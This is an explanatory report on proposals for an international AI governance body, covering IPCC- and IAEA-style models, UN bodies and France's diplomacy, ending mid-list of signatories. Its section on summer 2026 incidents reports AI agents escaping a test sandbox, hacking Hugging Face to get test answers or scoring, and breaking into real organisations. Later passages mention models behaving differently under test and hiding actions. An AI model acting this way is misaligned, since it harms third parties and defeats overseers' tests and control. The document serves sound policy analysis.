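# Proposals for an international AI organisation and France's bid to lead AI governance

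## What an international AI organisation would do, and what exists today

An international AI organisation is a standing body that several states set up to help govern advanced AI. A few exist as of December 2026. They study AI, share information and hold discussions, but only the European Union, which has an AI law for its own market, can order an AI developer to do anything. Since 2018, governments, companies and scholars have proposed stronger bodies. Most of the proposals are modelled on either the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites, or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors assess climate research.

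France has sought to lead throughout. In September 2026 it took the matter to the UN Security Council, and President Emmanuel Macron called for an international AI organisation. On 9 November it launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a voluntary declaration. According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

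People who call for "an international organisation for AI" may want very different things, such as a panel of forty scientists who write a yearly report or a corps of inspectors with a right to enter data centres. So it helps to settle what the body would do before arguing about whether to have it.

### Why the risks cross borders

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that no country can manage frontier models alone. These are AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The paper's eleven authors came from several universities and from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which develop such models. People in one country use models that a company in another country trained. Someone who uses such a model to design a toxic chemical or write malware can cause harm in any country, and an accident can spread just as far. A state with strict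 rules is therefore still exposed to whatever other countries allow.

Ho and colleagues also describe a problem of incentives. Advanced AI could give a state so much geopolitical advantage that each state has a reason to go easy on its own developers, and opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness in 2023. The problem gets worse over time, because an ability only a few firms can produce today comes within reach of many others fairly soon. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years.

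There are also less alarming reasons to create an international organisation. Clashing national rules can slow trade in AI products, and poorer countries may lack the computing power, training and internet access to benefit much from the technology.

States deal with many cross-border harms through parallel national laws or treaties with hardly any staff, so none of this proves that the world needs a new organisation. The main argument for one is the incentive problem. A government that expects others to undercut it will hold back its own developers only if it can see what the others are doing, and somebody has to do that monitoring.

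### The incidents of summer 2026

Until 2026 this argument rested mostly on forecasts. That July, OpenAI ran a security test of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, has written that the agents went there to steal the answers to their test. The independent evaluator METR, which investigated in August, thought they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored it.

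Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs for anything similar and found three cases, the earliest from April. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told its Claude models to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models instead reached real organisations and got in by simple means such as weak passwords. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration in a test environment that another firm had supplied. Anthropic has since reported a fourth case. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

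These events make a strong case for incident reporting, a duty or promise to tell authorities or other states about serious AI failures. Hugging Face announced the attack before anyone had worked out whose model was behind it. Two of the three organisations that Claude entered had not noticed. Anthropic investigated only because OpenAI had spoken up. The events make a weaker case for a worldwide body, because both developers are American and a US law could have required them to report. An international body that tested models itself would also run the same risk as the British institute did.

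The incidents had an immediate effect on diplomacy. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), Barrot says France called the Security Council meeting because of them, and adds that it would be naive to suppose that governments know of every case. Two days before that meeting, Norway and Finland launched a statement by national leaders. It opens by citing AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

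### Seven jobs

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that an international body might perform. Four concern research and its spread: doing or funding safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and models. Regrouping these functions slightly and adding one gives the seven jobs that governments now argue over.

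- Assess the science. Experts sift the research and tell governments what it supports, so that states at least argue from the same facts.
- Set standards. The body writes down how developers should test, secure and release a model, and helps national regulators who lack the staff to work this out for themselves.
- Verify. An outside party checks that a state or developer does what it has promised. At the mild end, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. At the intrusive end, inspectors look for large data centres and go inside.
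- Convene states in an emergency. Someone receives the warning of a serious failure and gets governments talking within hours or days. This is the addition: Ho and colleagues do not list it.
- Enforce. Breaking the rules has to cost something. In Ho and colleagues' account the pressure would come mostly from states, which could refuse AI products from countries that the body had not certified, or make access to advanced AI and computing power depend on taking part.
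- Develop AI jointly. Several states pay for one project, whether to build frontier models or only to make them safer.
- Spread access. The body gets useful systems to countries that cannot build or afford them, along with the training and infrastructure to use them.

Some of these jobs require much more of governments than others. A government risks little more than embarrassment from a scientific assessment, but verification may require it to let foreign inspectors into buildings that hold its most valuable secrets. Some of the jobs also conflict. A body that spreads powerful general-purpose systems widely will find it hard to contain dangerous ones, because they may be the same systems.

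### The organisations that proposals copy

Four existing institutions come up again and again.

The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy. Through its safeguards, it also accounts for, monitors and inspects nuclear material to detect any diversion to weapons. If a state cheats, the agency's board reports it to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish the state itself.

The IPCC assesses published climate science for governments and does no research or regulation of its own. According to Ho and colleagues, 234 scientists from 66 states wrote one recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers.

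CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs accelerators that its member states fund jointly because none would build them alone. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Anyone who proposes "a CERN for AI" has to decide whether to keep the publication requirement, since people might use a published frontier model to cause harm.

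The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets standards for air safety and navigation. National authorities write the standards into their own law and apply them to airlines, and ICAO audits the authorities. States can close their airspace to flights from countries that do not meet the standards, so governments have a commercial reason to comply even though ICAO cannot enforce the standards itself.

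### Four possible institutions

Ho and colleagues group the functions they identify into four hypothetical institutions. They leave open whether states should create new bodies or adapt existing ones, and do not claim that their grouping is the best.

A Commission on Frontier AI would do for AI roughly what the IPCC does for climate. It would bring together experts from many countries to establish what science can say about AI's benefits, risks and possible remedies. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" describes this aim as worthwhile in most circumstances but questions whether a broadly representative commission could reach agreement. Climate scientists had a mature discipline that could resist political pressure, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was thin in 2023. AI also changes faster than a large committee can report on it. Smaller and less official panels might work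 better.

An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents are ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and reviews whether countries follow them. This is the most ambitious of the four and faces the most difficulties. International standard-setting is slow, and states may fear that others will cheat in secret or that inspectors will take secrets back to their own countries. The organization would also have to keep revising which models are dangerous enough to cover, because last year's frontier model is already outdated and in wide use. Ho and colleagues see a dilemma over membership. A club, meaning a group of willing states that agree rules without waiting for universal membership, can decide quickly but may then find it harder to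 bring in the countries it left out.

A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or build advanced systems and distribute them. The authors compare it with Gavi, the partnership that buys vaccines in bulk for poorer countries, and with the reserve of reactor fuel that the IAEA keeps for states. Membership, which brings access to the technology, could be a reward for states that accept the rules. The authors are doubtful, partly because they think lack of access is only a small part of what keeps poor countries from benefiting, so the money might do more good elsewhere. They also note that a collaborative strong enough to matter to world politics would have to hold and secure technology that others could misuse.

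An AI Safety Project would be the closest equivalent to CERN. It would bring leading researchers together and give them large computing resources to work on making AI systems reliable and hard to misuse. It would need access to developers' models, but companies have good commercial reasons to refuse because outside researchers might copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies where their work has the most effect.

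The paper lays out options but offers no evidence on them beyond brief comparisons with older bodies. It remains useful for showing that the obstacles depend on the organisation's job. Slowness is a serious objection to a standard-setter but a much lighter one to a research laboratory. Secrecy hampers inspectors and joint researchers but hardly affects a panel that reads published papers.

### What exists in December 2026

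The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies without a vote on 26 August 2025. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members produce one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a danger but may not tell governments what to do about it. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and others exchange views. Neither body may deal with military AI. The Assembly gave them no new budget, so they rely on support "within existing resources" and voluntary donations. It will review both bodies at its eighty-second session and decide whether to continue their mandates.

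The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to the UN's summary, it warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities (UN, 2026). The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The next session is due in New York in May 2027 (UN, 2026).

Technical skill in testing models sits in a separate network of national institutes, formed in 2024. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator, as the British government announced in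 *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name dropped the word "safety", and the work became narrower and more technical. In July 2026 the members completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which advises outside testers on how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and get the best performance from a model. Any future inspector would need this kind of guidance, since two laboratories that test the same model differently cannot settle whether it has exceeded a set limit. But the guidance is only advice, and the network cannot require developers to hand over their models. Its members also still have their own interests. The American institute said in February 2026 that it would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement, according to NIST (2026),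 the US standards agency to which it belongs.

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large advanced economies, started its Hiroshima process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October it published a voluntary code of conduct asking developers of advanced AI to assess risks before and after release and to share information about incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, collects companies' own accounts of how they apply the code. The OECD also maintains AI principles, which states endorse without legal obligation, and an observatory that compares national policies. Ho and colleagues consider this work an early attempt to build consensus.

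China is not a member of the G7, the OECD or the ten-member testing network. It does take part in the UN bodies, but these may not prescribe policy or address military AI. No existing body includes both leading AI powers and has the means to check anything. No body is responsible for worldwide verification, enforcement or emergency response.

### Who wants what

BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing disagree about whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market. The table shows positions from summer and autumn 2026. Most come from speeches to the Security Council on 23 September, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. The leaders' statement is given as Stanciuc (2026) described it in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*,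 and the UN Secretary-General's position comes from July remarks published by the UN (2026).

| Who | Jobs they want done | By whom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Michael Kratsios, White House adviser) | Sharing best practices | National governments with their own expertise; no global regulator | Hürriyet Daily News |
| China (Fu Cong, UN ambassador) | Stronger regulation, emergency response | States, cooperating across borders | Hürriyet Daily News |
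| France (Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister) | Regulation | An international framework | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Britain (Ed Miliband, foreign secretary) | Protecting the public | Not technology companies alone; AI to be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing of frontier models | Possibly an international oversight body | Stanciuc |
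| Anthropic (Dario Amodei, chief executive) | Common testing standards, verification, incident reporting, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons | International agreements and reporting mechanisms | Hürriyet Daily News |
| OpenAI (Sam Altman, chief executive) | Making the most important decisions about AI | Accountable governments, cooperating internationally | BNN Bloomberg |
| UN Secretary-General António Guterres | Shared rules, help for countries that lack capacity | All states, through the Global Dialogue | UN |

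## The case for a scientific panel like the IPCC

Of the seven jobs, assessing the science requires the least from governments, and its supporters think it has to come first. States that disagree about what AI systems can do, or about how easily people could lose control of them, are unlikely to agree on rules. Each government will trust its own experts or companies and suspect its rivals of raising alarms to slow it down. A panel of scientists from many countries would give them all the same account of the science to argue from.

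Most governments could not produce such an account themselves. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote in its first report that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. Such a country has to rely on the developer's claims or on the judgement of a government that has the expertise. A panel also limits national sovereignty very little, since governments can ignore findings they dislike.

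### How the IPCC works

The UN's weather and environment agencies founded the IPCC in 1988. Nearly all the world's governments have joined. They meet to set the rules of procedure, agree the outline of each report and elect the scientists who lead the work. Governments and observer organisations nominate the authors, whom the IPCC does not pay. The authors state how confident they are in each conclusion.

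IPCC authors send a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments, and they have to answer every comment. The 2021 volume on physical science received more than 78,000 comments. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with authors in the room. Any delegation can object to a sentence, but the authors can refuse wording that the underlying chapters do not support. The delegates accept the long chapters as a whole and do not edit them.

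Under the IPCC's bargain, governments help choose the questions and approve the summary, while scientists keep control of the evidence. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes this arrangement in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A full IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

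The approval meeting is slow, but it gives the IPCC much of its authority, because a government that has agreed to a sentence in front of everyone else cannot easily dispute it at the next climate negotiation.

### The International AI Safety Report

President Macron wanted an "IPCC for AI" as early as 2018, and the Global Partnership on AI grew out of that plan. Two later bodies have come closer to the original idea.

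The International AI Safety Report began at the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. Governments there commissioned a review of the research on general-purpose AI and its risks, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government published an interim version in May 2024 as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the AI summit in Paris. Ninety-six experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. In the UK government's announcement, Bengio called the report a common basis for policymakers to understand what these systems can do, what could go wrong and what might help.

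The contributors review published work, as IPCC authors do, but they do not need governments to approve their text. They soon found one report a year too slow and issued two shorter updates, in October and November 2025. The second full edition, with more than 100 contributors, appeared in February 2026.

According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio told a meeting about the new edition that month that a key change since the first was the rapid rise of AI agents that work for long periods, hold login credentials, use the internet and interact with one another, all with less human oversight. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The scientific review's warning was highly relevant, but it did not prevent the break-in.

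### The UN panel

Unlike Bengio's report, the UN panel also covers jobs, health, education, human rights, culture and the environment. It also has a firmer legal basis. Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly appoints the members for three years, with no more than two from any one country or employer and none from the UN's own staff. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair has to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

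More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General picked 40 and put the list to the Assembly in February 2026. The United States asked for a vote, though it had let the founding resolution pass without one six months earlier. Its delegate cited sovereignty and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. Ukraine abstained and objected to the Russian member's links with state institutions. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the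 impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The vote complicates the claim that states give up almost no sovereignty to a panel. This panel cannot regulate anything, yet the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, objected to it on grounds of sovereignty. The panel still started work within weeks, with two American and two Chinese members, the most the resolution allows from any country. Inspectors could not have started work in the United States over its objection, because they need the consent of the state they inspect.

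The members first met on 3 March and published their preliminary report within four months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They reported that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%. They also listed questions they could not yet answer with confidence, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how far it makes a deliberately caused pandemic more likely. Governments hear confident claims about both questions from people who want to sell AI or stop it, so there is some value in a panel telling them that nobody knows the answers.

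The panel's funding is weak relative to its mandate. It thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, for contributions it could not have done its work without, and did not list France among the contributors.

### Whether a panel can keep up

The IPCC's six-year assessment cycle would be too slow for AI. The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow more than a thousandfold between assessments. The trend may not last six years, but a report on AI that old would still be mostly out of date.

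Yearly reports only reduce the problem, since the same trend implies growth by a factor of three to eight in twelve months. The panel's July report went out of date in less than a year. It described AI systems that broke safety instructions in laboratory settings, and that same month OpenAI's agents did something similar to a real company.

The founding resolution offers a remedy by letting the panel publish shorter thematic briefs whenever it sees a need. The panel released the first on 21 September, about two months after the break-in and two days before the Security Council met. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, Bengio said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and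 that all three had now come together. The panel looked beyond the explanation that OpenAI had merely neglected basic security. It worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that uncertainty about one is no evidence that people will stay in control.

So a panel can respond to an event in weeks, but with less scrutiny. Oweke points out that the briefs are checked less than the annual report, and the panel released the September brief as an "advance unedited version". The IPCC spends years on review to catch mistakes, and many mistakes would undermine a scientific body whose only power is its credibility. Even two months is far too long in an emergency, but an emergency requires convening states, which is a different job from assessing research.

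### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

Much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the firms that build them, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. In its July report the panel wrote that AI firms largely design the tests of their own products, and that government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can also recognise tests and may behave differently during them. One promising way to detect this is to examine a model's internal workings, which requires deeper access than outsiders usually get.

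The resolution gives the panel a mandate to synthesise existing research but no right to demand anything from developers. If a company does not publish a worrying result, the panel cannot include it in its synthesis.

Of all the objections to the IPCC model, this one has the weakest answer. The scientists could be given a right of access, but it would mean little unless a government enforced it, and for most frontier models the government that would have to do so voted against the panel. A panel that could require companies to open their records would also be doing verification, and its supporters could no longer say that it demands almost nothing of states. More modestly, national testing institutes could pass on what they learn, with commercial secrets removed. That would help, though the international testing network cannot compel developers either.

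Appointing company employees to the panel does not solve this problem. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. They know things that outsiders do not, but their employers may not want that information published in a UN report. For this reason, Oweke doubts that the panel can maintain the independence from industry that almost every government said it wanted.

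### Who controls the wording

Governments can weaken a text when they approve it line by line. The usual remedy is to have scientists write one document and governments another, and the UN separates the two more than the IPCC does. The UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings. Governments give their views afterwards at the Global Dialogue, where diplomats write their own summary.

Developing countries had wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries rejected anything that might let governments influence it. The resolution hardly mentions detailed working methods because the two sides could not agree on those either. After the February vote, Britain's delegate urged the panel's new members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

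Governments can easily disregard a report they had no hand in, and Oweke warns that scientists who are wholly cut off from governments can become irrelevant to them. The IPCC accepts some dilution of its summary in return for its members' public endorsement. The UN panel gives up that endorsement in return for independence. This probably suits AI better for now, because by the time the United States and China had negotiated a text on the risks of frontier models line by line, the findings could be out of date.

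Scientists can also dilute a report without pressure from diplomats. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI, which describes systems that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who design and train them. Salvaggio thinks the 40 experts took a political position by trying to sound neutral, because policymakers elsewhere will copy the definition. The charge is only partly fair. The same report places decisions about safeguards and release inside private firms, and Salvaggio quotes with approval a line attributing harm to design and deployment. But definitions do get reused, and the panel's own echoes earlier ones from the OECD and the EU's AI Act.

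### From findings to decisions

When the panel launched its report, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Governments have been unable to claim ignorance about climate change since 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. That assessment helped bring about the UN climate convention two years later, but the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half.

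Nobody can tell how much higher emissions would be without the IPCC, so the record does not prove that the panel has failed, but it does show that agreement on the facts is not enough. The ozone case suggests that full agreement may not even be necessary. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy ozone, in 1987, before scientists had confirmed what was causing the hole over Antarctica. A scientific panel has reported to them regularly since then, and they have tightened the limits in response until almost all production has stopped. Ho and colleagues list this panel, the UN Environment Programme's scientific assessment panel, alongside the IPCC as a model for AI. It succeeded because governments already had a treaty with adjustable limits and the few companies that made the chemicals could sell substitutes, not because its scientists were better than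 the IPCC's. Frontier models are also built by only a few companies, but those companies have no substitute they would be as happy to sell.

Noovo Info's *IA* (2026) reports that Olivier Faure, the leader of the French Socialist Party, wants national leaders and a group of experts to meet every year to take stock of AI's possibilities and limits, as they do for the climate with the IPCC and the COPs, the annual conferences of the climate convention's member states. Faure, who is seeking the presidency through a primary, was speaking at a debate on AI in Marseille on 25 September 2026, the day that Macron called for an international organisation.

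Much of this already exists, since the UN panel reports each year to a meeting of governments. Faure's version would bring in leaders, who can commit a country in a way that delegates to a two-day dialogue cannot. But states at a COP negotiate under a treaty, and there is no such treaty for AI. Faure spoke only of taking stock.

Faure also wants a French public authority, modelled on the country's medicines agency, to test AI systems before they go on sale and identify the dangerous ones. This is the part of the plan with legal force, and it might help an international panel more than the yearly summit would. A regulator that can keep a product off the market can insist on seeing the evidence, and could pass some of it on to the panel's scientists. Testing before sale would still come too late to prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was running its own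 tests.

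## The case for an agency with inspectors like the IAEA

Inspectors can ask for information that AI developers choose not to publish, which a scientific panel has to do without. The case for copying the IAEA rests on incentives, because a government that expects its rivals to cheat will not hold back its own developers. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states' ability to reach agreements on AI can depend on whether they can verify them. If so, inspectors matter even if they never catch a violation, because honest states will not sign without them.

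The standard warning for AI agreements is the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which created no inspectorate. Members who suspect a violation can do little more than consult one another. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that the Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly went on developing biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The paper's first lesson for AI is that an agreement needs strong powers of inspection and monitoring.

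### How safeguards work

Under IAEA safeguards, a state that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must first declare all its nuclear material to the agency and give it the designs of the plants that process that material.

Each plant's operators then record all the material that enters and leaves, and from time to time they count and measure what they have. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the inventory sent to the agency gives the material's type, quantity, location and form (pellets or powder, for example), and any changes since the last report. The agency's analysts take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the closing stock. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". The instruments may have been imprecise, or somebody may have taken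 the material.

Since the accounts could be false, inspectors visit to check them. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and seals. A seal shows the next inspector whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot stop them from doing so.

Inspectors also need a threshold for how much missing material is too much. The agency uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. How quickly the agency must detect a loss depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. For separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, it aims to detect a loss of this size within a month. For the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor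 fuel, the goal is a year, because a state would first have to enrich it further.

According to Krawec, the agency's analysts compare what a state declares and what inspectors find with a third set of information, including news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. They reach a conclusion about each country roughly once a year. Krawec credits much of the system's success to these overlapping sources, since a state that lies has to make its lie consistent with all of them.

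More than 140 states have chosen to accept the Additional Protocol of 1997, which extends IAEA inspections beyond declared nuclear material. These states must also declare uranium mines, certain research, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at a day's notice, and swab surfaces for microscopic traces of undeclared nuclear material.

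If the agency finds a breach, the case goes to its 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can tell the offender to remedy the breach, cut off the agency's help and report the matter to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can order sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

### What the inspectors caught and missed

Iraq joined the NPT and let inspectors check its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre. During the 1980s it also ran a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors did not visit because Iraq had not declared them. The agency reported nothing wrong. It discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors the power to go anywhere in the country. The inspectors dismantled the programme, and the earlier failure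 to detect it led to the Additional Protocol. In early 2003 the inspectors reported no evidence that Iraq had restarted the programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own searches later confirmed the inspectors' findings.

In North Korea, the inspectors found early on that the government's declaration was wrong. It told them in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it had declared. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the Board reported the country to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze the known plants from 1994 but broke down in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the NPT, and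 in 2006 tested a bomb. The Council imposed its first sanctions that year, thirteen years after the Board's report.

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. When it admitted this in 1993, inspectors used years of operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium it had produced, and found no sign that it was hiding any. But South Africa opened its files because it wanted the world to believe it, and a state with something to hide would not have done so.

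In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran had a secret enrichment site at Natanz. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. Under a deal in 2015 Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and the most intrusive monitoring the agency had anywhere. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, until the United States abandoned the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed them. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which could no longer say where the uranium was.

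None of these four states made a bomb from material that the agency was monitoring at the time, so it has a good record of tracking the material it monitors. It has been worse at finding secret sites, where it has depended on exiles, foreign intelligence or the state's defeat in a war. Inspectors also have little control over what happens after they report a violation. Akash Wasil, who examined Iran, Syria and Russia in Lawfare, argues that proposals for an IAEA for AI have to account for such problems, which also affect a similar agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In 2017, for example, Russia used its veto to end an international investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for a nerve gas attack.

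### The bargain behind the inspections

States accepted all this because the NPT, which took effect in 1970, offered them benefits in return. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. In exchange, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology and could expect help in developing it. The five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but those that joined promised to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed.

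The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to open all their nuclear sites. Each has offered the agency a list of civilian facilities that it may choose to inspect, and IAEA inspectors do not count French or American warheads. The heaviest duties fall on the countries that renounced nuclear weapons. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay on lessons from arms control history, finds a similar pattern across 128 agreements. As monitoring powers grow, so does the burden of complying, while the power to contest the monitors' findings lags behind. The essay warns that an AI agency could leave the Global South with the burden and little of the authority, and that this would be unstable as well as unfair.

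Poorer countries could raise that complaint about any AI agency, but the NPT's structure creates a bigger difficulty. The leading powers build the most dangerous models, so AI inspectors would need access to the most closely guarded work of the strongest states, which IAEA inspectors do not have.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a better precedent than the IAEA. It applies the same rules to all its members, including the United States and Russia, and inspects private chemical plants as well as military stockpiles. Even so, when the US Congress put the chemical weapons treaty into law in 1998, it let the president refuse a short-notice inspection on grounds of national security.

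### From OpenAI's proposal to the Call for Control

The best-known proposal for an AI agency of this kind came from OpenAI, a company that it would cover. In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*, about AI far more capable than human experts. They thought the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for projects to build it. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would be subject to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their release. Projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and national governments could then adopt them.

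António Guterres said the following month that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only the UN's member states could create one. In July he also named ICAO and the IPCC as possible models when he addressed the Security Council. Two years later the member states created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, neither of which can carry out inspections.

The authority OpenAI proposed would deal with developers directly. Ho and colleagues left open whether their Advanced AI Governance Organization would do the same. They described an option between self-reporting and inspecting data centres, in which the organisation checks whether each country has adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. They expected agreement to be harder to reach as monitoring became more intrusive.

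Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) worked out this middle course in detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would agree minimum standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them. National regulators would deal with the companies, and the organisation's inspectors would not normally enter a laboratory. The paper gives two reasons for preferring this to the IAEA's method: states with leading developers would worry less about losing industrial secrets, and a local regulator could respond quickly to a violation.

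As a penalty, countries in the scheme would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. Sanctions usually work less well because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate.

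The scheme is clever, but it depends on many rich countries joining. If the United States stayed out, members would have to turn away American products. Customs officers also cannot tell which AI model helped write the software in a car. The scheme covers only civilian AI, on the expectation that military arms control would be slower. A government could therefore remove its most advanced project from the organisation's oversight by putting it under military command.

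National leaders took up the idea on 21 September 2026 in "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the Call for Control), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise. They also ask UN members to start from existing mechanisms and "explore creating" a new institution that would set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a measured level of ability at which agreed duties or meetings begin.

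The leaders who signed at the launch were:

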